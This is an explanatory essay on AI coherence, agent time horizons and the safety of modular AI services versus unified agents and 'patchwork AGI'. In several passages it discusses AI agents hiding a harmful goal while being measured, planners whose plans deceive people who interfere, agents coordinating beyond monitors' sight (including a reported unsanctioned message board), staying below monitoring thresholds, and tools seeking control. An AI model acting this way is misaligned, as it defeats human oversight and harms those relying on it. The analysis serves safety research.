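The best-known attempt to measure repeatability comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

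$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

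The score can rise while a model improves. If the correct answer to a question is a dose of 100 mg, two models might compare as follows:

| Model | Average answer | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 120 mg | 10 mg | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Larger | 102 mg | 6 mg | 4 | 36 | 40 | 90% |

The larger model's average is closer to the right dose, its answers vary less, and its total error is less than a tenth as large. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias shrank more than its variance.

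Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged, so the researchers used a similar formula based on the probability of each option. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared the result with passing every test.

### What the hot-mess experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They also repaired software in SWE-bench and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

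On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Since models think longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly more incoherent errors than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less incoherent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the two halves.

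Averaging several attempts by o4-mini on GPQA also reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, up to 32, but didn't change bias. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were more incoherent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The study also includes an older survey in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations,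 AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They recommend relatively more work on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it, and on badly chosen training goals. Such goals would add bias no matter how capable the model became.

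### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. He also argued that coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that none of the results supports conclusions about superintelligence.

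One of the paper's authors acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Another apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it. The conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the current text uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. But the second author defended the finding about length as extremely robust, and he considers measured trends a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

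In a later critique, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model's most common answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, the bias is practically zero and the formula counts all the remaining error as variance. When they ran invented answers through the original code, a model that answered correctly in eight of nine attempts scored 1.0, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer in eight of nine scored 0.125. A question that a model always gets wrong adds to its total error but not to its variance, and so lowers its score. A larger model that gets such questions right can therefore score higher than a smaller one even if its answers vary less.

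Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data for three model families, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This greatly weakens the claim that larger language models are less consistent on hard questions, but it doesn't greatly weaken the finding about length. The score rose on hard questions even though the most common answer is wrong more often there, which should lower the score.

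*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of length may instead be a property of the questions. Many questions may have only one or two answers that a short argument can justify, while a long argument can make several others look plausible. Attempts with long arguments would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. The comparison between attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation is still useful to an operator, who can expect a long chain of reasoning to be less repeatable, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose its aims.

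### Error-incoherence and danger

Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails or how much harm each failure does. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't steadily pursue goals contrary to his interests.

The author who defended the paper thought this model would still be better than one with a large bias, because any wrong goal would probably differ between instances and over time. His argument is statistically sound if the errors are independent. If 10,000 instances each push an outcome by one unit in a random direction, the pushes mostly cancel out, leaving a net effect of about 100 units. If they all push the same way, the effect is 10,000 units. Shared bias is therefore a particular risk for a system made of copies.

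The two also disagreed about whether the measure would detect a model that hides a harmful goal. The author argued that the goal would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. RobertM replied that such a model could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The measure could detect the hidden goal only if the model acted on it during the test. The researchers acknowledge that they need tasks with a well-defined correct result, which limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

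A system whose behavior varies may still have an aim. One commenter under the post noted that random play is often the best strategy in a game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any predictable player, so a player who wants to avoid losing should vary their moves.

### Keeping to a goal through a long task

An agent can also fail because the instructions it read at the start lose their influence on what it does later. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes this from a failure to look for important information and from a flaw in the model's values. It proposes testing for this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it still had the right values but had lost track of the goal. The post predicts that most failures on long tasks are of this kind but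 offers no data.

The research organisation METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a long horizon must usually keep to its goal. A short horizon is harder to interpret, because the agent may simply lack a necessary skill.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he treats an agent like a radioactive atom that has the same chance of decaying in every minute. A task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

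$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours should complete half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours, found by solving 2<sup>−t/16</sup> = 0.8 for t, and its 99% horizon is 14 minutes.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 40% lower than the constant-rate model predicts.

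The gap might come from the measurement. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the AI model has reached the upper end of what those tasks can measure. The constant-rate model would fit an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes if the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours. But if the true 50% horizon were longer than 16 hours, as "at least" allows, the gap would be wider. METR also reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so a poor fit could affect either.

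Another possibility is that agents fail less often per hour on longer tasks, perhaps because many attempts go wrong at the start. Gus Hamilton fitted curves of the form

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

to METR's data. Here s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The two figures for Claude Mythos Preview imply a κ of about 0.69, inside his range for leading models. Ord accepted the result. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he wrote that Hamilton had shown "pretty convincingly" that failure rates decrease.

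The choice of curve matters most when work must be reliable. With a κ of 0.69, the 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes instead of 14. Ord notes that Hamilton's estimates of this horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and that the data hardly constrain either estimate.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling curve doesn't prove that agents become steadier as they work, because the same curve can arise if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 130 hours on half of all tasks and 4.4 hours on the rest. It completes 92% of the easier 16-hour tasks and 8% of the harder ones, or 50% overall. For 3.1-hour tasks, it completes 98% and 61%, or 80% overall. These totals match both of METR's figures, although the failure rate never changes during any task.

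Repeated runs can help distinguish between the explanations. If failure rates are constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a 16-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 32-hour task succeeds. In the mixture above, both are about 42%. For five leading models in an older METR dataset, Zhao found that pairs of runs succeeded together more often than this rule predicts. That would fit a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's reading. It could also mean that human working time is only a loose measure of difficulty. The result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in a newer dataset it changed with how METR had obtained the human times. To settle the question, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths.

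### Whether models have consistent preferences

An agent with a stable goal should be able to rank outcomes. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If it preferred C to A instead, it might pay a little to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up back at C with less money.

Graham and colleagues summarise several tests of this. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave language models thousands of choices between two outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it, plus some random variation. In the standard version of this method, the chance of choosing A over B is

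$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A is one point above B, B is one point above C, and every σ is 1, the model should choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it in fact chose A over C only half the time, no set of utilities would fit well. The fit improved steadily with model size, which suggests that larger models have more consistent preferences.

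The main objection is that a forced choice can create the appearance of a preference. A model with no preference still has to name an option, and a slight association with a word may determine which one it names. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option in another 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Tests from 2026 found further problems. Ajayi and colleagues made controlled edits to the options. A model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved A over B, but models at every level of capability often failed to do so. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences didn't predict how models behaved on real tasks. So although larger models' answers seem to fit a ranking better, that ranking may apply only to one kind of question.

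Graham and colleagues looked only for contradictions that are hard to excuse. They asked each model 175 short, clear questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and repeated each question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic held on average the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The test is deliberately lenient, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

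Models with narrow further training did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Versions trained on economics answers with a political slant also contradicted themselves more than the original model, although they were just as good at school mathematics. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary material into the economics training, coherence returned to normal.

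This finding suggests that specialists made by fine-tuning copies of one model could lose coherence. But most of the study's training sets were designed to teach bad or biased behaviour, and none trained a model for ordinary specialist work such as toxicology or tax advice, so it is unclear how much coherence useful specialists would lose.

### When consistent members form an inconsistent group

Even if every specialist is consistent, their joint decisions may not be. The standard example is the discursive dilemma, in which three judges decide whether a defendant must pay damages. The law requires payment if and only if the defendant had a valid contract and broke it.

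| Judge | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant do what it forbids? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's conclusion follows from that judge's own answers. But the court finds, by majority vote, that the contract was valid and that the defendant did what it forbids, but that no damages are due. More intelligent judges could produce the same result, because none of the three made a mistake in reasoning.

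In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that forms a picture of its environment, has goals for that environment, and acts to achieve them. A group can meet this definition, but only if it avoids contradicting itself. List and Pettit had earlier proved that voting separately on each question can't guarantee consistency. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts whatever consistent opinions each member holds, counts all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

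A group therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It could let one member decide everything, but then it would just repeat that member's opinions. List and Pettit prefer that the group stop settling every question separately. The court could vote only on the contract and the conduct, and derive the verdict from the results. It would then order the defendant to pay, even though two of the three judges think this is wrong. Alternatively, it could check each vote against its earlier decisions and, when they conflict, revise either the new vote or an earlier decision.

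In their account, a group becomes an agent by reasoning as a whole in this way. Its views depend entirely on its members and how it is organised, but no one can work out its view on a question just by counting the members' views on that question.

How a collection of AI specialists combines its members' judgments can affect safety. Suppose a drug must be safe, effective and possible to manufacture. A toxicologist agent thinks it is unsafe, a pharmacologist agent thinks it is ineffective, and an engineer agent thinks it can't be manufactured, but each agrees that the drug meets the other two conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so a system that voted on each condition separately would approve a drug that all three specialists would reject. If each specialist instead decided the condition in its own field, the drug would fail all three and the system would reject it.

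Exact copies with the same information would rarely have this problem, since they would usually agree. Specialists with different training and evidence disagree more, so they need better rules for combining their judgements. A single coordinator could apply those rules but, like any central coordinator, would slow decisions down.

However, agents that behave differently may still have the same aims. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models a game in which two agents each choose to go ahead or give way. If one goes and the other gives way, they earn an average of 4 points each. Without a signal to tell them apart, the best they can do in equilibrium is choose at random, which earns them an average of 2.5 each. In the model, a population of identical agents can split into leaders and followers once the agents remember their past roles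 and others can recognise them. The paper uses theory and simulation and doesn't test language models, but it shows why an observer can't infer the number of aims in a system from the number of roles.

### Whether capability brings coherence

Many writers on AI risk expect more capable systems to be more coherent, because hard problems take many steps that have to fit together. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one commenter argues that a system without the ability to fit steps together could know a great deal but couldn't solve new problems by breaking them into familiar ones. Another says that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would have to be good at pursuing long, complex goals together to get anything useful done. Companies also train their models to finish long tasks, and the length of the tasks models can complete has grown quickly.

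Hägele and colleagues reply that a language model isn't naturally a system that pursues a goal, because systems that pursue a single fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all those that could turn one state into the next. RobertM answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces without difficulty. The author who replied to him agreed that every interesting property takes work to train. The argument therefore shows that coherence won't appear by accident, but it gives little reason to think that training can't produce it. He also argues that companies work to reduce their models' total error and pay little attention to how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

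The sceptics have better examples from people and organisations. One commenter thinks Google is more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coherent because its parts fit together less well. A student who learns some theorems without connecting them to anything else can solve more problems than before, but has a less unified understanding of mathematics. People also take up new projects throughout their lives without needing them all to serve a single purpose.

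These examples are compatible with the case for coherence, because they concern consistency across tasks rather than within one. An agent can't finish a month-long project if it forgets what the project is for, so growing time horizons are good evidence that coherence within a task is increasing. But a chemist instance can finish its project even if its aims don't fit those of an instance that negotiates with suppliers. The finding that models express different values in different tasks suggests that such aims don't always fit. Developers could also train for agreement across tasks, but high scores on individual tasks wouldn't show whether they had succeeded.

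A less coherent system isn't necessarily less powerful than its rivals. Another commenter points out that such a system may be intelligent enough to limit the losses from its internal conflicts, and may gain more by acting now than by resolving them first. It could still overpower a less intelligent opponent with perfectly consistent aims.

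## Whether separate services are safer than one agent

Developers might build a superintelligent system from parts that don't need long-term aims, rather than trying to give the whole system the right ones. A translation program, for example, only has to translate the page it receives and doesn't need to plan beyond that. If enough such programs could together do every kind of work, people might get the benefits of superintelligence without any single system pursuing its own goals. Critics doubt that such a collection could compete with a unified agent, or that it would stay free of goals.

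### How comprehensive AI services would work

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most detailed version of this idea. Eric Drexler called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Its basic unit is the service, an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources and time.

Drexler starts from the way people already develop AI. Researchers choose a problem, define a range of possible solutions, write down a measure of success, and run an optimisation method to find a system that scores well. Each step is a task, so AI can gradually take it over. By 2019, programs were searching for better network designs, although humans still had to define what to search. As services take over more of this work, they produce better components for the next generation of development services. Progress could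 become very fast without any system rewriting itself, because one stable system builds another. People can test each new system before they use it.

No single service can do most tasks. But creating a new service is itself a task, as Shah (2019) explains in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. When people want something that no existing service can do, a development service can train a new system or combine several old ones. The collection can therefore cover any task, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive.

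A service can still know a great deal. A superb translator might need to understand chemistry, law and history, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Some services would also be agents, such as a system that drives a car. Drexler criticizes the idea of a single agent that can do everything, improves itself, and pursues an open-ended goal in the world.

### A request passing through the services

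Drexler illustrates the model with engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. A conversational service asks the council what it needs and learns that the bridge must span 40 metres, carry wheelchairs and cost less than two million euros. Another service turns these requirements into technical specifications, such as a maximum slope and a minimum load capacity. A design service generates candidates, a simulator tests them, and a scoring service compares the results with the specifications.

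The council may have forgotten to mention that boats pass under the bridge. A model that predicts what people approve and disapprove of could add this requirement or prompt the conversational service to ask. The council then chooses among several designs with different costs and risks. The system stores the useful designs in a library, and developers use measurements from the finished bridge to improve the services.

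If no existing service can predict how the bridge sways when a crowd walks across it, a development service trains one on data from other bridges, tests it and connects it to the simulator. The new service needs no information about the town's finances and never communicates with the council.

A single agent would have to do the same work, as Drexler points out, but the steps would be hidden inside it. With separate services, an engineer can check the specifications before the design starts, or run two competing simulators and compare their results.

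### Where the safety is supposed to come from

Many arguments about dangerous AI start from the observation that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A service whose task ends in an hour gains nothing from money it could spend next year. Drexler also expects optimisation to keep services focused, because a bridge designer that uses computing time on anything else will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. Operators can control what each service reads, what it remembers and which other services it can contact, and can have independent critics look for flaws in every proposal.

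Advice is a harder case, because an adviser affects the world through the people who follow its advice. Drexler's answer depends on what developers reward. Suppose a plan is worth v if the client carries it out and nothing otherwise, and the client accepts it with probability p. A developer who rewards results rewards p × v on average. An honestly described plan with a value of 10 and a 50% chance of acceptance scores 5. A worse plan with a value of 7 scores 6.3 if a slick presentation raises its chance to 90%, so the adviser learns to persuade. If the developer rewards only v, the better plan scores 10 and the worse one 7, and persuasion doesn't raise either score.

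This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but nobody can observe the value of a plan that the client rejected, so developers would have to estimate it. An adviser might learn to exploit mistakes in the estimate. Drexler adds that competition could bring manipulation back, because companies may earn more from advice that people like than from advice that helps them.

Drexler doesn't claim that a world of services would be safe. Malicious people could use them, companies could build more addictive products, and somebody could ask the services to build the kind of agent he wants to avoid. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) also thinks services could be safer and easier to control, but still worries about misuse.

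Drexler's main defence against dangerous agents is that superintelligent services would exist first, so people could use them to build strong security systems before such agents appeared. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an agent from the services as soon as they became available, which would leave no time to prepare. He also worried that the services most important for safety would be among the last to arrive, because they depend on many simpler ones that would already be in wide use. Shah agreed that this seemed right. The model's safety therefore depends heavily on the order in which services appear, which is hard to predict.

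### Whether unified agents would perform better

Even if separate services are safer, developers may abandon them if a unified system works better. Shah thought this likely because systems trained as a whole had repeatedly beaten systems assembled from hand-designed parts, for example in computer vision. In speech translation, if one service transcribes the words and another translates them, the second service doesn't receive the tone of voice that could show the speaker was joking. A system trained on the whole task can use that tone in its translation.

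In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) gives writing that review as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He kept in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he revised often, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could form that impression and another write the review. He also notes that people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so building these abilities into many services separately may be wasteful.

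Ngo accepts that a superintelligence might have modules. But he objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each one does, because the best division into modules may make no sense to humans. This creates a dilemma for Drexler's model. Powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

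Drexler replies that the work has a structure whether or not developers make it visible. Methods for designing computer chips differ from methods for designing aircraft, and even a general system would need both. Separate parts are also easier to test, reuse and repair. This argument is persuasive for the footbridge, where a specification can include nearly everything the designer needs to know, but less so for tasks like Ngo's review, where much of the relevant information is hard to put into a message.

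Users may also prefer systems that act on their own, which would threaten the model of separate services. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern distinguishes tools, which only provide information, from agents, which also act on it. He argues that agents will outcompete tools partly because human approval becomes the slowest step and, by Amdahl's law, limits the speed of the whole process, as in rapid share trading.

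Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, and the players' role later shrank to little more than preparing openings. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

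Drexler replies that speed matters mostly for tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares. People have time to make strategic decisions themselves, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, yet that strategy provides for an immediate response. Similarly, people could approve a policy in advance and let machines carry it out quickly.

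But Ngo argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. A board could still keep one for legal reasons or out of caution. The executive's choice would remain a safeguard only if the executive could recognise a bad option, which becomes harder as the options get more complicated.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at and which data to collect. Suppose a chemist wants to know the lowest of 1,023 concentrations at which a compound kills a cell culture. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs only ten tests. A system that has to fix its list of tests in advance must try all 1,023 to be sure of finding the exact threshold. Gwern adds that an agent can match a tool by choosing not to act, provided it has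 learned when acting doesn't help.

This is a strong argument against confining AI to answering questions. It is weaker against Drexler's model, because a service can choose its own experiments and still stop after ten tests. Gwern counts any useful choice as a form of agency, including which part of an image to examine, whereas Drexler worries about open-ended goals. *Tools want to become agents* addresses that worry more directly, arguing that the best plan a capable AI finds will often use the AI itself, since it is one of its owner's most effective resources. For example, an AI asked how to run a factory may recommend that it run the factory itself.

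### Goals that no single service holds

A collection might also behave like an agent even though every part has a limited task, possibly because of the service that coordinates the others. Ngo argues that this coordinator needs broad knowledge of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and may have to run for a long time to carry out a complex plan. If the coordinator develops a goal, it can pursue it through services that each do only what it asks. Drexler could divide the coordinator into bounded services too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version would work as well.

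A planner can cause similar trouble even if it stops after an hour. Dai gave the example of a service that writes a plan to cure cancer. The service finishes once the plan is written, but the plan could run for years and include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah acknowledged the problem. He thought dangerous steps would be easier to find in a written plan than in an agent's aims, though he said he couldn't really explain why. People can read a plan of a few pages, but Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who has the planner write for other machines instead of people.

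Goals can even arise without a planner or an overseer. Suppose one service writes advertisements and another moves money each week towards those that earn the most. If advertisements that frighten people earn 5% more per euro than the rest, and budgets grow in proportion to earnings, the frightening advertisements' share of the budget rises from 1% to about 11% in a year and 62% in two. Neither service aims to frighten anyone, and each looks only one week ahead, but an outside observer would still see the system get steadily better at frightening people.

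Drexler anticipated this kind of problem. He wrote that there is no sharp line between deliberate maximisation and behaviour shaped by blind selection, and he called for more study of how connected services might come to act like agents. A monthly review of the advertisements could stop the drift in this example, but only if the reviewer knows what to look for.

Individual services might also acquire aims their developers never intended. Competition removes wasteful behaviour only when the waste shows up during training or use. An unwanted aim that affects one request in a million barely reduces performance, so selection may leave it in place. Shah also points out that a trained system with access to external memory could learn or plan while in use, outside the limits of its training. Gwern found this kind of worry mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3 imitate agents convincingly, even though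 the language model had only learned to predict text.

The fine-tuning experiments by Graham and colleagues also suggest that narrow training can have wide effects, so a limited training task is weak protection on its own. Operators can rely more on limits they enforce from outside, such as no lasting memory, few permissions and a fixed end to each run, because these work even when training goes wrong.

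### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Drexler describes systems that people would build deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider what might happen if nobody planned the whole system. In their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually.

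In one example, agent A takes a request for a financial report and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures to analyse trends, and A combines everything into a summary. Together they produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

The economic case for specialists is that the best general model costs too much for most work. Suppose a company has a million invoices to process, and a leading model costs 5 cents per invoice while a specialist costs a tenth of a cent. Using the leading model for all of them would cost $50,000. If a router sends 99% of the invoices to the specialist and the hardest 1% to the leading model, the bill falls to about $1,500. Tomašev and colleagues expect such savings to create a market of many cheap agents, and systems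 that choose between them. They think specialists could remain slightly cheaper even if the prices of leading models fell a lot.

A network of agents grows faster when they are easier to connect. Common standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, let agents find and use tools or each other's skills without custom software for every connection. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays difficult, but if it comes to take almost no effort, the network could become much more capable before anyone has prepared safeguards.

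A patchwork AGI might also be hard to recognise. Nobody would announce its release, and it could emerge gradually or after someone introduced a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Some members could be people, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

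### Why testing each agent is not enough

Standard safety tests examine one model or agent at a time, so they can miss abilities that exist only in combination. Suppose one agent can only prepare payments and another can only approve them. Testing each agent alone will show that it can't send the company's money to a stranger. Together they can, and neither needs a harmful goal to do it if a forged invoice fools them both.

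Agents can also cooperate without exchanging messages that a monitor could intercept. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. Testing one algorithm alone would not reveal this, because the high price depends on how the others respond. Operators may also be wrong about which agents can communicate. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during a July 2026 evaluation.

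Testing a whole group of agents is harder than testing each agent alone, because the number of possible groups grows quickly as agents are added. A hundred agents can form more than 75 million different groups of five. Agents also join, leave and change, so a group that passed its tests last month may be different now.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to regulate the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves. In their proposal, agents trade services inside a controlled environment with a limited number of monitored connections to the outside world. Each agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner and permissions that match its role. If activity rises suspiciously fast, automatic circuit breakers slow or stop it.

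Charges and deposits would give agents and their owners a reason to behave well. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before a risky task, an agent would leave a deposit and lose it if an overseer found misconduct. A deposit of $1,000 outweighs a dishonest gain of $200 only if the chance of detection is above 20%. A deposit also works only if the agent or its owner cares about losing money.

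Automated monitors would look for groups of agents that stay together and suddenly gain new abilities, and trained human overseers could step in. Some warning thresholds would be secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. When many agents contribute to a harmful result, it may be impossible to blame any one of them, so the law could hold the group responsible as a single entity, as it does with companies. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents.

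Tomašev and colleagues believe that external interactions may be easier to govern than the internal reasoning of a single AGI. That is plausible where agents exchange readable messages through known channels. But every connection that makes the market useful can also spread harm, and there may be far too many transactions for people to review. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. The researchers acknowledge these problems and that many of their measures still need development, so there is little evidence yet of how well the measures would work together.

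They rely on several layers of defence because any one may fail, and they require the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated. An extra check, such as the second toxicologist agent screening the same compounds, adds little if it misses the same dangers as the first.

### The comparison with corporations

A corporation also consists of people with limited jobs, budgets and deadlines. A payroll clerk doesn't need an opinion on the ten-year strategy, and no employee could build an airliner alone. This supports Drexler's claim that an organisation can have very broad abilities even if no single mind has them all.

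There is less reason to hope that limited parts will produce a whole without goals. A company can pursue profit for a century even though every employee eventually leaves. As List and Pettit argue, a group can be an agent with goals of its own. Ngo imagines companies gradually replacing their managers with AI until one combined system makes the decisions under an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

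Human organisations also have safeguards that software lacks. A clerk who receives an illegal order can refuse, resign or call a journalist, and may do so from conscience or fear of prison. Developers can train a service to refuse, but it has no life outside its job, and all copies of it may fail to refuse for the same reason. Internal friction also slows large companies, which gives outsiders time to notice what they are doing. Tomašev and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to communicate much faster and to need fewer layers of management, because one coordinator can contact every member directly.

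In some ways software is easier to control than a workforce. Unlike an employer, an operator can test a service a million times before using it, erase its memory after each task, or restart it from a saved state. Comparing a group of services to a workforce is most useful for questions of liability and auditing, where the law has long experience with groups, and least useful for predicting how quickly a group of services could go wrong.

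### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Drexler revisited his model after GPT-4 was released, and thought it still described the use of AI quite well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and language models showed that one general system could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to create specialists, since developers can adapt a general model with further training or a prompt. He also conceded that language models weakened his argument that a single broad system would be too complicated to build. General agents, he acknowledged, might be easier to build than he had thought.

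By late 2026, companies were selling both separate services and agents. Translation, transcription and document processing are bounded services in Drexler's sense, although a general model often does the work. The leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are general systems that can give a single answer or act as agents that run programs and work through long tasks. Gwern was right that users would want tools to act, and Shah and Ngo were largely right that broad systems would take over work that once seemed to need separate systems.

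A general model can still do a bounded job. A coding agent that repairs one program and then stops fits Drexler's definition of a service, even if the same model could also write a legal brief. The bounds are becoming looser as agents take on longer tasks. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, which the paper cited as evidence that no single agent was close to general ability. METR's 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. An agent that works for days with a large budget and many permissions still has formal limits, but they rule out far fewer harmful plans.

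The patchwork hypothesis has mixed support. Agents delegate work to each other, and in experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with a coordinator did much better than single agents at financial analysis. But many current teams contain copies of one general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues describe much of their specialisation as superficial. The real differences come mainly from tools, permissions and the documents each copy has read. If one copy can do most of the work alone, testing that copy alone is more informative about the group than it would be in a true patchwork.

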